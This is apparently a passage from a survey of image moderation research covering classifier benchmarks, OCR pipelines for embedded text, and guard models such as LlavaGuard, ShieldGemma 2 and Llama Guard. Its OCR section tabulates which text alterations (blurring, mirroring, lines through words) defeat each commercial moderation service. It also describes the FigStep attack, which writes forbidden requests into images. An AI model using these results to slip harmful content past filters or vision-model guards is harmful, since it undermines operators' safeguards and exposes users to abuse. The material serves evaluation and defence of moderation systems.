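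| Classifier | Real images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| NudeNet | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V | 0.87 | 0.83 |

NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, which were trained on real images, did worse on generated ones, while MultiHeaded showed the reverse. Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the generated images that filters missed looked like paintings or grids of small pictures. To test the effect, they restyled real photographs as oil paintings or rearranged them into grids. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the changes grew stronger, but only 17 original photographs passed the quality checks. Qu and colleagues also acknowledge that it is debatable whether a painting of something unsafe is itself unsafe.

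Generated images were not consistently harder to classify than real ones. Q16's F1 score was lower on generated images for violence (0.61, against 0.69 on real images) but higher for shocking content (0.84, against 0.63). GPT-4V scored 0.71 overall on both kinds of image, but its score was lower on generated images for hate (0.25, against 0.56) and higher for political content (0.91, against 0.61). F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images, which was 36% for the real images and 44% for the generated ones, so part of any difference may come from that share rather than from how the images look.

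GPT-4V had the best overall score and covered all 11 categories, but classifying 1,000 images cost about $20 and took 50 minutes. In the hate category, it wrongly flagged 42.5% of the harmless images. Q16 flagged only 16.6% of the harmless images but missed 30.6% of the hateful ones. Both models missed the same 58 hateful images, some of which showed neo-Nazi symbols. These models are long out of date, and their scores are now useful mainly for showing what guard developers were trying to improve on.

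### The dispute over UnsafeBench's labels

Three of the researchers did all the labelling for UnsafeBench. Two judged each image, and the third also judged the images they disagreed on. Their agreement was 0.47, which is usually considered moderate, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Google relabelled part of the UnsafeBench test set for *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on its own image guard, and kept 603 images that fitted its policies on sexual, violent and dangerous content. So few images still counted as violent or dangerous that it compared guards on those two categories mainly by false alarm rate instead of F1. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues later cited this work in *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) as evidence that UnsafeBench may contain "mislabeled" images, and avoided relying on its labels.

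"Mislabeled" is probably too strong a word for much of this, because Google judged the self-harm images by its policy on dangerous content, which prohibits material that facilitates or encourages harm. A picture of a wound could be unsafe under a self-harm category but acceptable under that policy. Still, a guard's score on UnsafeBench partly measures how closely its policy matches three annotators' opinions, so small differences between guards' scores mean little.

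The test was also easier than real moderation in one respect. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) points out that the original procedure specified which policy the model should apply to each image. An operator doesn't know in advance which rule an upload might break.

### What developers tried next

Qu and colleagues used their dataset, UnsafeBench, to train a replacement for the filters they had tested. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of the images and, for comparison, trained simple classification layers on top of CLIP. On the remaining 20%, the CLIP layers did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.84 for LLaVA. On five datasets from other sources, the CLIP layers averaged 0.75, while the fine-tuned LLaVA averaged 0.84, about the same as GPT-4V. The CLIP layers had apparently learned more patterns specific to UnsafeBench.

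The fine-tuned model also replaced the fixed list of concepts with a list of categories in its prompt. Some training examples paired an unsafe image with a list that omitted the category it violated, and the correct answer was "safe". This taught the model to apply the list it was given, so a user could select categories without retraining it. However, the external datasets covered only a few kinds of harm, so they provide little evidence of how well this worked for the rest.

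In *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, Wang, Hu and colleagues at Meta (2025) tried to do without labelled training images. They argue that a rule such as "should not depict sexual images" is too vague even for experts to apply consistently. They had a language model rewrite each rule until it was specific enough, then split it into conditions that a vision-language model could check one at a time. A rule against fatal injuries, for example, becomes three questions: whether a person or animal is visible, whether the body has visible, bloody injuries, and whether those injuries seem likely to cause imminent death. The image breaks the rule only if every answer is yes. With a 76-billion-parameter model, the method caught 95.9% of unsafe images at an accuracy of 94.8%. Those results are for the rewritten rules, so an operator would still have to decide whether they prohibit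 what the original rules were meant to prohibit.

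## Harmful text inside images and the use of OCR, 2018 to 2026

The models in the Hateful Memes test received each caption as typed text, but a platform usually receives only the picture, with the words already in it. Someone can therefore try to get a threat past a text filter by uploading a screenshot of it. The text filter has no text to check, and an image filter that looks for objects and scenes detects only dark marks on a pale background, which don't resemble nudity or gore. Words that exist only as pixels in an image, known as embedded text, therefore need a separate check.

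Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, measured how often image filters miss offensive words inside generated pictures. They had five image generators produce pictures containing such words, then ran two of the older filters, MultiHeaded and the Stable Diffusion checker, on them. For comparison, they extracted the words with OCR (optical character recognition) and passed them to the text classifier Detoxify.

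| Image generator | Flagged by MultiHeaded | Flagged by the Stable Diffusion checker | Flagged by OCR and Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 16% | 46% | 91% |
| SD3 | 14% | 33% | 76% |
| Infinity | 10% | 31% | 65% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 6% | 34% | 61% |
| SDXL | 7% | 27% | 50% |

The Stable Diffusion checker did better than one might expect of a filter not trained to read. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the underlying CLIP model's ability to associate pictures with text. OCR did far better, but it still missed between 9% and 50% of the pictures. Detoxify had flagged all the words when they were typed, so the misses came from the generator's spelling or from the OCR. These figures measure recall, not false alarms.

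A vision-language model can read text in an image without separate OCR software. This is useful in a guard, but it also lets the guarded model follow a written instruction that its guard failed to detect. In 2023 Gong, Ran and colleagues presented FigStep, an attack that writes a forbidden request into a picture. The attack made embedded text a well-known weakness of vision-language models.

### How an OCR pipeline works

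Facebook was already extracting text from uploads on a huge scale in 2018. Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar (2018), in *Rosetta*, describe the system it built, and an engineering post, Facebook's *Rosetta* (2018), adds that it processed more than a billion public images and video frames a day. The extracted text went to photo search and to classifiers that looked for hate speech, among other uses. A moderation pipeline built on such a system works as follows:

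1. A cheap image classifier estimates whether the picture contains any text. Pictures below a threshold skip the remaining OCR steps.
2. The software shrinks the picture to 800 pixels on its longer side. A detection network proposes rectangles that probably contain a word, with a confidence score for each, and the software discards duplicates.
3. The software crops each word and rescales it to a height of 32 pixels. A recognition network then predicts the most likely character at each position across the crop.
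4. The software joins the words into lines, using the position of each rectangle.
5. A text classifier judges the result.
6. The operator combines that verdict with the image filter's, for example by blocking the picture if either one flags it.

The recognition network makes more predictions than there are letters, because a wide letter covers several positions. It can also predict a blank. For the word "LEARNING", it might produce "L-EE-A-RR-N-I-NN-G", where each dash is a blank. The software then merges neighbouring repeats and deletes the blanks, which leaves the word. Because the network predicts characters instead of choosing words from a dictionary, it can read web addresses, slang and deliberate misspellings.

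### What each step can lose

The system must detect and recognise a word before the text classifier can use it. If each step succeeds independently for 95% of words, both succeed for about 90%, and a five-word threat comes through complete only 60% of the time. In practice, the extracted word is often only partly wrong. Borisyuk and colleagues report that when detection went wrong, the recogniser could still recover the word with a single wrong character in around 37% of cases. That is good enough for photo search but may not be for moderation, because one wrong character can turn a slur into a string that the text classifier has never seen. Some of the pictures that Detoxify missed had small spelling errors, though people could still recognise the words as offensive.

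How well a network detects text depends on the kind of text it has learned to find. Borisyuk and colleagues first trained their model on a public collection of photographs containing signs and other lettering, but it did poorly on words that users had added to photographs. To correct this, they generated about 400,000 training images with overlaid words. Facebook acknowledged that its synthetic training data favoured meme-style captions and somewhat reduced accuracy on signs and storefronts. It also listed rotated, warped and obscured text as unsolved problems.

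Handling many languages makes it harder both to recognise characters and to put them in the right order. Rosetta treated Arabic as if it ran from left to right and reversed the predicted characters afterwards, so one network could handle both directions. Facebook said this worked surprisingly well, but warned that a single model for many languages might be mediocre in each of them. Human-labelled examples were also hard to get for many languages.

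Even a perfect transcript of the words in an image leaves out the picture. Kumar and colleagues give the example of "yellow fever", which means a disease in a picture of a hospital but can refer to a sexual preference and become offensive next to people of certain ethnic groups. A text classifier receives the same two words in both cases, so better OCR does not help detect this compositional harm, which the Hateful Memes test measured.

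### Testing commercial services with altered text

People can evade moderation by making any of these steps fail. In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) first looked at how real users do this. They collected 5,000 images from Twitter, Instagram, Sina Weibo and Baidu Tieba, and three annotators found 240 toxic images deliberately altered to get past moderation. From these, the team identified 21 kinds of alteration, such as scribbling over the words, blurring them or hiding them among harmless text.

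They then used metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that should not change the correct answer, and checks whether the software's answer changes. They took abusive messages, spam and pornographic text in English and Chinese, kept only the sentences that a service already flagged, and turned each one into an image with one alteration. The words were still harmful, so a verdict of "not toxic" counted as an error. Twenty crowd workers checked a sample of 210 images and mostly agreed that they were toxic (4.46 on a scale of 1 to 5) and that real users might make them (4.05).

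The services were the March 2023 versions from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The table shows the share of abusive messages that each service missed after some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Share of real examples | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling | 46.3% | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Text running right to left | 14.9% | 8% | 4% | 48% | 22% | 26% |
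| Blurring | 14.6% | 90% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Rotating the picture | 7.9% | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Mirroring the picture | 7.5% | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Adding harmless pictures | 5.4% | 100% | 0% | 72% | 10% | 6% |
| Lines through the text | 3.8% | 78% | 50% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Unusual font | 1.7% | 2% | 4% | 14% | 30% | 6% |
| Rotating each character | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |

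The services were vulnerable to different alterations. Placing the abusive message between harmless pictures always defeated Google's service but never Microsoft's. Drawing lines through the text always worked against Tencent's service and had no effect on Baidu's. An attacker who knows which service a platform uses could choose an alteration that defeats it and apply it without technical skill.

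The error rates of up to 100% that Wang and colleagues emphasise occurred only with particular alterations. Scribbling, by far the most common alteration among real users, hid at most 34% of the abusive messages from any service, though it hid 68% of the spam from Tencent. When the 21 alterations are weighted by their share of the real examples, the average miss rate for abusive text ranges from about 33% for Microsoft to 52% for Alibaba. Even that average could be too high, since the examples came from posts visible on the platforms, which had presumably already got past moderation. The services caught an average of 97.8% of 150 harmful images that Wang and colleagues gathered from the internet and did not alter.

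The researchers could not retrain the commercial services, so they tested retraining on their own pipeline, which combined Tesseract, an open-source OCR program, with a text classifier based on the language model BERT. They retrained both parts on 1,000 altered images that had fooled the pipeline. Before retraining, the pipeline missed between 44% and 100% of abusive messages, depending on the alteration. Afterwards it missed between 4% and 36%, with mirrored images still the hardest. Accuracy on unaltered test sentences stayed about the same.

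This is a large improvement, but the retrained pipeline was tested only on the kinds of alteration it had trained on. It may also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues labelled all the text from the 1,000 images as toxic, including any characters the OCR had garbled, and do not mention adding harmless altered images for balance, so the classifier may have learned in part that garbled text is toxic. The unaltered test sentences would not reveal this, but harmless images that are hard for OCR to read, such as a blurred photograph of a restaurant menu, might.

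### Reading with OCR, with a vision guard, or with both

A vision guard that processes the image directly, without relying on an OCR transcript, keeps the layout and scene and can in principle judge the words in that context. To do so, its vision encoder has to preserve the words, and the rest of the guard has to use them.

Image encoders seem to preserve clear text. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed the name of a wrong object on photographs from 100 categories, then trained a simple classifier to recover that name from the output of CLIP's image encoder. The classifier was right more than 99% of the time for every encoder size they tried. The test used plain words in ordinary fonts, which is an easier case than scribbled or blurred ones.

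Text in an image can also mislead an encoder that can read it. When Hufe and colleagues asked CLIP to name the object in photographs with printed words added, its accuracy fell from 74–85%, depending on the model's size, to 47–62%. Their defence, which switches off the parts of the network that pass on information about text, raised accuracy to 67–79%. A simple alternative, blurring any text found by an OCR detector before running CLIP, did better on all five models, raising accuracy to 69–81%. It changed accuracy on photographs without added words by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

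That result concerns misclassified objects, where the words are a distraction and should be removed. In a harmful message, the guard has to judge the words themselves, so blurring them would remove the content it needs to check. Switching off CLIP's ability to read has a similar drawback, as it lowered scores on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 percentage points. An operator could still run two checks in parallel, using OCR to copy the text for one and then blurring it for the other, so that an image filter can judge the scene without being misled by a label.

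In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) compared a system that uses OCR with two vision guards, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. KidsNanny is a commercial child-safety product, and its developers ran the test themselves. An image classifier and an object detector examine the picture first. If they find something suspicious, or if the picture contains text, a language model receives the names of the objects and the extracted words, but not the picture. The test used sexual content from UnsafeBench, including 44 images in which safety depended mainly on the words.

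| | Harmful images caught, of 25 | Harmless images flagged, of 19 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny | 25 | 8 | 0.12 seconds |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 | 14 | 1.1 seconds |
| LlavaGuard | 14 | 7 | 4.1 seconds |

KidsNanny's speed advantage is clear, and it comes from not having the language model process an image. The accuracy figures are much less certain. KidsNanny caught all 25 harmful images, but with so few images its true recall could be as low as 89%, and it also flagged 8 of the 19 harmless ones. Panchal and colleagues didn't run the visual stage alone on these 44 images, so their results don't show how much OCR contributed. On the full set of 1,054 images, adding the language model and OCR caught only about two more harmful images overall. Either the visual stage had already flagged most of the 25, or the second stage cleared nearly as many harmful images elsewhere as it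 newly caught.

The figures for ShieldGemma 2 also contradict each other. Its reported recall of 40% on another subset, 257 images with both text and visual content, means that it missed 93 harmful images. But its reported recall on the full set, which contains that subset, allows at most 44 misses. LlavaGuard's figures do not have this contradiction. It caught 75% of the harmful images in the same subset, compared with 90% for KidsNanny, but raised fewer false alarms (about 22 on the 102 harmless images, against 34). Some of KidsNanny's lead may therefore come from flagging images more readily.

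When a vision guard misses a harmful message, it may have failed to read the words, or it may have read them and judged them acceptable. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (2025), a study of perception failures in vision-language models, separates these two causes. The researchers first gave the model each post as text, once complete and once with the key words masked, and kept only the posts it judged a violation when complete and acceptable when masked. If the model then judges the same post acceptable when the words are camouflaged in an image, it probably did not see them.

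Some newer guards make this visible to an operator by writing out what they read. Xuanwu VL-2B, a moderation model described in *Xuanwu* (2026), first describes the picture, then lists all the text it can find, compares that text with the rules and gives a verdict. In one example, a drinks advertisement full of printed ingredients also contains a handwritten code, "yyKhxa", of the kind sellers use to lure customers off a platform. The model picked it out because the handwriting did not match the rest of the layout, which a plain transcript would not have shown. This single success does not show how often the method works.

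Running OCR with a text guard alongside a vision guard should catch more than either alone, since they fail for different reasons. If one catches 80% of harmful images and the other 70%, and their misses are independent, then flagging whatever either one flags catches 94%. If their false alarms are also independent, two guards that each flag 2% of harmless images would together flag almost 4%. Two guards that judge separately can also both miss compositional harm. KidsNanny only partly addresses this problem, because its language model receives the words and, in place of the scene, a list of safety-relevant objects that may well not include a hospital ward.

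## LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2: judging an image by itself, 2024 to 2025

Older image filters such as NudeNet had fixed outputs, so an operator who wanted a different rule had to change the filter itself. With a vision-language model, a developer can write the rules into the prompt and fine-tune the model to apply them, as Qu and colleagues did with a short list of categories. LlavaGuard, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and other German institutes, used a detailed policy with exceptions. Two of its developers, Schramowski and Kersting, had built Q16. *LlavaGuard* first appeared in June 2024 and was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. In April 2025 Google described ShieldGemma 2, which covers three kinds of harm. Both guards judge a single image without the conversation around it.

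### Nine categories with exceptions

The default policy in *LlavaGuard* has nine categories, each with a list of what an image should not contain and a list of what it can.

| Category | Not allowed, for example | Allowed, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, humiliation, harassment | Demeaning people for their race or religion | Discussion of historical events involving hate |
| Violence, harm or cruelty | People planning or engaging in violence | Educational content about violence |
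| Sexual content | Erotic content | Sex education, affection between people |
| Nudity | Visible genitals or nipples | Artistic nudity that does not show them |
| Criminal planning | People planning or committing theft or kidnapping | Crime prevention |
| Weapons or substance abuse | Use of illegal drugs, promotion of alcohol | Weapons in a legal and safe setting |
| Self-harm | Content that romanticises suicide | Information about where to find help |
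| Animal cruelty | Explicit cruelty | General information about the subject |
| Disasters or emergencies | People killed or hurt in a disaster | Respectful news coverage |

LlavaGuard's answer has three fields in a machine-readable format. The rating is "Safe" or "Unsafe". The category is the part of the policy that best fits the image, even if the image is safe, and the rationale is a short explanation. LlavaGuard rated a photograph of the burning World Trade Center "Unsafe" and put it in the disasters category. When the prompt declared that category acceptable, it returned the same category but rated the photograph "Safe".

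The exceptions are meant to stop the guard from flagging, for example, every medical picture that shows a naked body, but applying them still takes a lot of judgement. One historical photograph in the test set shows a man beside a bus and a sign reading "Colored Waiting Room". LlavaGuard rated it unsafe because the sign promotes discrimination, and its developers present this as the right answer. A history teacher could apply the same policy's exception for historical events and rate the photograph safe.

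### Labelled images and edited policies

LlavaGuard's developers started from the Socio-Moral Image Database, the collection of morally rated pictures used to build Q16. Most of its unsafe pictures showed violence or hate and almost none showed sexual content, so they added images from Google and Bing searches until every category had at least 100 images of varying severity. They labelled about 3,200 images themselves, giving each a category and one of four ratings from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe", and discussed edge cases until they agreed.

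All the annotators were white men between 20 and 40. Discussion makes labels consistent, but it doesn't show whether other people would label the images the same way. In the published examples, an image of a soldier with a rifle is labeled safe, while one of a person holding a bottle of alcohol is labeled unsafe because it promotes drinking.

Like Qu and colleagues, the developers trained the model to apply whatever policy it was given. They added copies of unsafe images with edited policies:

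1. In some copies, the policy declares the violated category acceptable, and the correct rating changes to "Safe".
2. In others, the policy declares up to three different categories acceptable, and the correct rating stays "Unsafe".

The second kind of copy keeps the model from learning that any exemption in the prompt means the image is safe. The edited copies brought the dataset to 5,466 samples, of which 3,242 use the default policy. The published scores imply that the 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard correctly changed its rating to "Safe" on 80 of 90 test samples of the first kind. But switching off a whole category is a simple edit, so this result doesn't show how well the guard would follow a newly written rule.

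A larger model, LLaVA-34B, wrote the rationales after receiving the human rating and category. GPT-4o graded these at 9.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.8 for rationales that LLaVA-34B wrote without that information. For the first kind of edited copy, the developers appended a stock passage saying that the policy allows the category and the image is therefore safe. LlavaGuard repeats this passage almost word for word in its published answers, so in these cases an operator can learn little from the rationale about how the model reached its verdict.

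### Accuracy by model size

The developers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of safe images that the guard passes. The June 2024 version of *LlavaGuard* tested three model sizes on 599 samples. The final version used newer base models and 824 test samples, so results for different sizes are comparable only within a version.

| Version | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Recall |
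|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 7 billion | 89.5% | 93.1% |
| June 2024 | 13 billion | 89.8% | 91.0% |
| June 2024 | 34 billion | 90.7% | 87.5% |
| June 2025 | 0.5 billion | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| June 2025 | 7 billion | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Model size made little difference. The 34-billion-parameter model had the best balanced accuracy of the first three. It missed more unsafe images than the 7-billion-parameter model, but made up for this by wrongly flagging fewer safe ones (6%, against 14%). The smallest model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and scores only two points below the 7-billion-parameter model.

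Fine-tuning mattered far more. The base model for the newer 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard scored 60.8% before this training, and GPT-4o scored 72.9%. The developers also trained an image encoder, SigLIP 2, on the same dataset, and it reached 73.7%. Some of its errors came from samples with edited policies, most of which it got wrong. Based on the published percentages, its balanced accuracy without those samples would be about 79%, compared with 89% for the smallest LlavaGuard. So using a vision-language model seems to have helped even when the policy stayed the same.

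All these scores measure agreement with the developers' own labels. The 7-billion-parameter LlavaGuard reached 93.9% on images the developers had rated as clear cases and 87.8% on borderline ones. They also asked three colleagues to review its answers on 105 images each, and these reviewers accepted 88% of the ratings, 87% of the categories and 81% of the rationales. The reviewers saw LlavaGuard's answer next to each image and marked it "correct" or "incorrect", which probably produced more agreement than asking them to label the images independently. In one known error, LlavaGuard flagged signs that forbid the sexual harassment of nurses, apparently because it mistook the warning for an instance of harassment.

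### Explanation before or after the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend only on those before it. If the rating comes first, the rationale can justify it but not change it. While preparing the 2024 workshop version of *LlavaGuard*, the developers used 345 held-out images to compare putting the rating first with giving the category, then the rationale, and then the rating.

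| Model | Balanced accuracy, verdict first | Balanced accuracy, explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 64.4% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA 13B | 56.4% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA 34B | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 83.2% | 75.8% |
| LlavaGuard 13B | 86.1% | 88.5% |

Asking for the explanation before the rating helped the larger models and hurt the two smallest. With this order, LlavaGuard 7B caught 97.3% of the unsafe images, up from 85.1%, but it also flagged 46% of the safe ones, up from 19%. Only about 74 of the images were unsafe, so a gain of two or three points could be chance, but the jump for LLaVA 13B and the overall drop for LlavaGuard 7B are too large to be chance. The developers describe the comparison as another evaluation run and mention no retraining, so the fine-tuned models may have been answering in an unfamiliar order. The final version of LlavaGuard still gives the rating first.

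### Checking ImageNet and generated images

The developers ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, which Q16 had also screened. It assigned 105,000 to one of the nine categories but rated only about 20,000 unsafe, half as many as Q16 had flagged. Of the 36,000 pictures in the weapons and drugs category, it rated about 25,000 safe. The base model LLaVA flagged a similar number of ImageNet pictures, 23,000, but these included only 22% of the pictures that LlavaGuard had flagged.

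The audit also gives a rough check on false alarms. LlavaGuard's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 9.7% of the safe samples in its own test set. At that rate, it would have raised about 126,000 false alarms on ImageNet. It flagged only 1.5% of ImageNet in total, so its false positive rate on these mostly ordinary photographs cannot be much above 1.5%. The safe images in the test set are evidently harder, since many are borderline cases or are paired with edited policies. Nobody labelled all 20,000 flagged pictures, so the number that break the policy is unknown.

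Removing the flagged pictures barely changed the overall accuracy of an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which went from 67.2% to 67.4%. But the guard had removed up to 55% of the pictures in some classes, including assault rifles, missiles and syringes, and accuracy across the ten most heavily filtered classes fell from 53.6% to 46.9%. The policy allows factual content about legal drugs, so the loss of syringe pictures suggests the guard could also remove acceptable images from a medical dataset.

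The developers tested LlavaGuard on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, using about 1,100 prompts written to get past prompt filters and still produce unsafe images. They generated ten images per prompt, and LlavaGuard flagged about 2,200 of the 11,000, or 20%. It placed 293 in the sexual content category and rated 259 of those unsafe. The developers looked through some of the images and "largely agreed" with its ratings, but they give no count and did not measure how many unsafe images it missed. That omission matters because they list synthetic images as a future addition to the training data, and several older filters trained on photographs had done worse on generated images.

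### How Google trained ShieldGemma 2

ShieldGemma 2 is a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. *ShieldGemma 2* sets out three default policies. The first prohibits explicit or graphic sexual acts. The second prohibits dangerous content, which facilitates or encourages real-world harm, such as bomb-making or the promotion of terrorism. The third prohibits shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence.

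Where LlavaGuard's developers labelled a few thousand images by hand, Google automated almost everything. It produced the synthetic training images as follows:

1. Staff wrote down the policy, its exceptions and a few examples.
2. A generator built branching lists of topics, groups of people, settings, regions and picture styles.
3. It combined one entry from each list into a request. Terrorism, firearms, Africa and pointillism, for example, became a pointillist painting of a man shooting into a crowded market in Marrakech.
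4. Google's image generator Imagen drew about 10,000 pictures per policy.

For photographs, Google started with 10 billion captioned web images, ran a text safety classifier on the captions and kept images for which it gave at least one harm a probability above 0.1. Google then drew 120,000 of these at random. This is an easy way to find rare material, but it misses harmful images with harmless captions.

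Google also generated images from prompts that, according to a larger model, the earlier text guard ShieldGemma had misjudged. Without these borderline examples, F1 fell two to three points on dangerous content and violence and did not change on sexual content.

Gemini 2 Flash, a larger Google model, labelled ShieldGemma 2's training images using the policy and a few worked examples. This makes a new policy quick to add, but ShieldGemma 2 also learns any systematic mistakes in Gemini's labels. The expected answer was a plain "Yes" or "No" in half the training examples and also included a short rationale in the other half.

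### From "Yes" and "No" to a probability

Each request contains one image, one policy and the question of whether the image violates that policy. ShieldGemma 2 does not have to write an answer. The software reads how likely the model considers "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and computes

score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the token's probability, and T and α are settings. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.3, with the rest spread over other tokens. With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. Raising α to 0.1 pulls the score towards one half, giving 0.7/1.1, or 0.64. A T above 1 also pulls scores towards one half, by shrinking the difference between the two tokens' LL values.

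Google's *ShieldGemma model card* recommends using the guard to check images entering a vision-language model or leaving an image generator. An operator who wants to check all three policies sends three requests per picture, though the software can reuse most of the computation for the image. The operator can set a separate threshold for each policy. A game studio, for instance, might set a strict threshold for sexual content and a looser one for violence. LlavaGuard returns a rating in words, so its standard output has no score to compare with a threshold.

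### Google's comparison with LlavaGuard

Google tested the guards on about 500 images per policy. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1 in per cent.

| Policy | ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4o mini | LlavaGuard 7B, its own policy | LlavaGuard 7B, Google's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 87.6 / 89.7 / 88.6 | 77.7 / 87.9 / 82.5 | 68.3 / 97.7 / 80.3 | 47.6 / 93.1 / 63.0 | 67.2 / 98.9 / 80.0 |
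| Dangerous | 95.6 / 91.9 / 93.7 | 75.9 / 94.5 / 84.2 | 84.4 / 99.0 / 91.0 | 67.0 / 100.0 / 80.3 | 82.3 / 89.6 / 85.8 |
| Violence and gore | 80.3 / 90.4 / 85.0 | 78.2 / 82.2 / 80.1 | 40.2 / 100.0 / 57.3 | 36.8 / 100.0 / 53.8 | 39.8 / 100.0 / 57.0 |

LlavaGuard, using its own policy, had perfect recall on violence, but it also flagged most of the harmless images. Violations made up 32% of that set, so 500 images would include 160 harmful ones and 340 harmless ones. At a precision of 36.8%, LlavaGuard must have flagged about 435 images to catch all 160 harmful ones. About 275 of those were false alarms, a false positive rate of 81%. ShieldGemma 2 missed about 15 of the harmful images but wrongly flagged only about 35 harmless ones. Flagging every image would have scored an F1 of 48.5%, only five points below LlavaGuard.

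LlavaGuard's result for dangerous content is no better. The model card gives a precision of 67.8% and a recall of 47.2%, while the technical report gives 67.0% and 100%. Google does not explain the difference. Since 67% of the images in this set were violations, under either pair of figures an image flagged by LlavaGuard was about as likely to be a violation as one picked at random.

The test favoured ShieldGemma 2 in several ways, so these figures do not show that LlavaGuard is useless. All the images were synthetic and came from a Google pipeline that had also supplied training images for ShieldGemma 2, whereas LlavaGuard had been trained on photographs. The labels followed Google's definitions, and Google's policy prohibits only violence that is shocking, sensational or gratuitous. LlavaGuard's policy prohibits any picture of people engaging in violence, even a bloodless fistfight, so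 many of its 275 "false alarms" may be correct under the rules it was applying. Google also chose the best threshold for ShieldGemma 2 and Gemma 3, though for ShieldGemma 2 this added only 0.8% to F1.

When LlavaGuard was given Google's policy, its F1 on sexual content rose from 63.0% to 80.0%, about level with GPT-4o mini, so the definitions explain much of that gap. On violence, its F1 rose only to 57.0%, and it still flagged about 71% of harmless images. Either LlavaGuard kept to the definition of violence from its training or it handled Google's synthetic images badly, and this test can't distinguish between these explanations.

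The comparison with Gemma 3 is fairer because Google built ShieldGemma 2 from that model and both received the same policies. Fine-tuning raised F1 by 5 to 10 points, though some of that gain may still come from training on images from the pipeline.

Google's second test used the part of UnsafeBench it had relabelled, which includes photographs. On sexual content, ShieldGemma 2's F1 was 64.2%, down from 88.6% on the synthetic set but above GPT-4o mini's 57.1% and the 42.1% LlavaGuard scored with Google's policy. On violence, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless images and LlavaGuard 60%. Gemma 3 flagged 43%, compared with about 11% on the synthetic set, so results on generated images may not hold for other images. On dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 no longer had the lowest false alarm rate, flagging 11% of harmless images against 6% for Gemma 3 and 8% for GPT-4o mini. It caught every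 dangerous image while the other two caught 80%, but so few dangerous images remained after relabelling that the difference may be only one or two pictures.

Google says ShieldGemma 2 is not meant for images whose harm depends on how overlaid text combines with the picture, or for conversations that mix images with text.

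## Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation model: judging images in conversation, 2024 to 2025

LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 judge an image without the conversation around it, so they would give a photograph of a locked front door the same verdict whatever the user asked and the guarded model replied. The photograph breaks no rule by itself. Asking which company made the lock is harmless, but a question about how to open the door without a key could come from a burglar or from someone who is locked out. The model might reply by suggesting a locksmith or by explaining how to pick the lock.

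Meta's Llama Guard models can take the picture, the question and the answer together. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the operator's software inserts each picture into the Llama Guard 4 prompt at the turn where the user sent it, and the guard classifies only the last message from whichever side it is checking. The operator must leave out the answer when checking the user's message, but include the question when checking the answer, because a reply such as "yes, the one on the left" is unclear without it. Llama Guard 3 Vision, from November 2024, uses a similar prompt.

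### The 13 MLCommons hazards

The hazard list is based on one from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared AI benchmarks. Chi and colleagues define each hazard by what a response does. The table shortens their definitions and adds Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 score on responses in each category.

| Hazard | A response violates it if, for example, it | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Encourages terrorism, assault or cruelty to animals | 0.839 |
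| Non-violent crimes | Enables fraud, theft, drug-making or hacking | 0.917 |
| Sex-related crimes | Encourages trafficking, sexual assault or harassment | 0.797 |
| Child sexual exploitation | Describes or encourages the sexual abuse of children | 0.698 |
| Defamation | Makes a verifiably false claim likely to injure a living person's reputation | 0.967 |
| Specialized advice | Gives specialized medical, legal or financial advice, or presents something dangerous as safe | 0.764 |
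| Privacy | Reveals sensitive, non-public information that could endanger someone | 0.847 |
| Intellectual property | May violate someone else's rights | 0.849 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Enables the creation of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 0.995 |
| Hate | Demeans people for their race, religion or disability | 0.894 |
| Suicide and self-harm | Encourages suicide, self-injury or disordered eating | 0.911 |
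| Sexual content | Contains erotica | 0.947 |
| Elections | Gives wrong information about how, when or where to vote | 0.957 |

Under most of these definitions, a disturbing picture is not a violation in itself. If a user uploads a news photograph of a stabbing and asks where it happened, the model can name the city without breaking a rule, but it would break one by praising the attacker.

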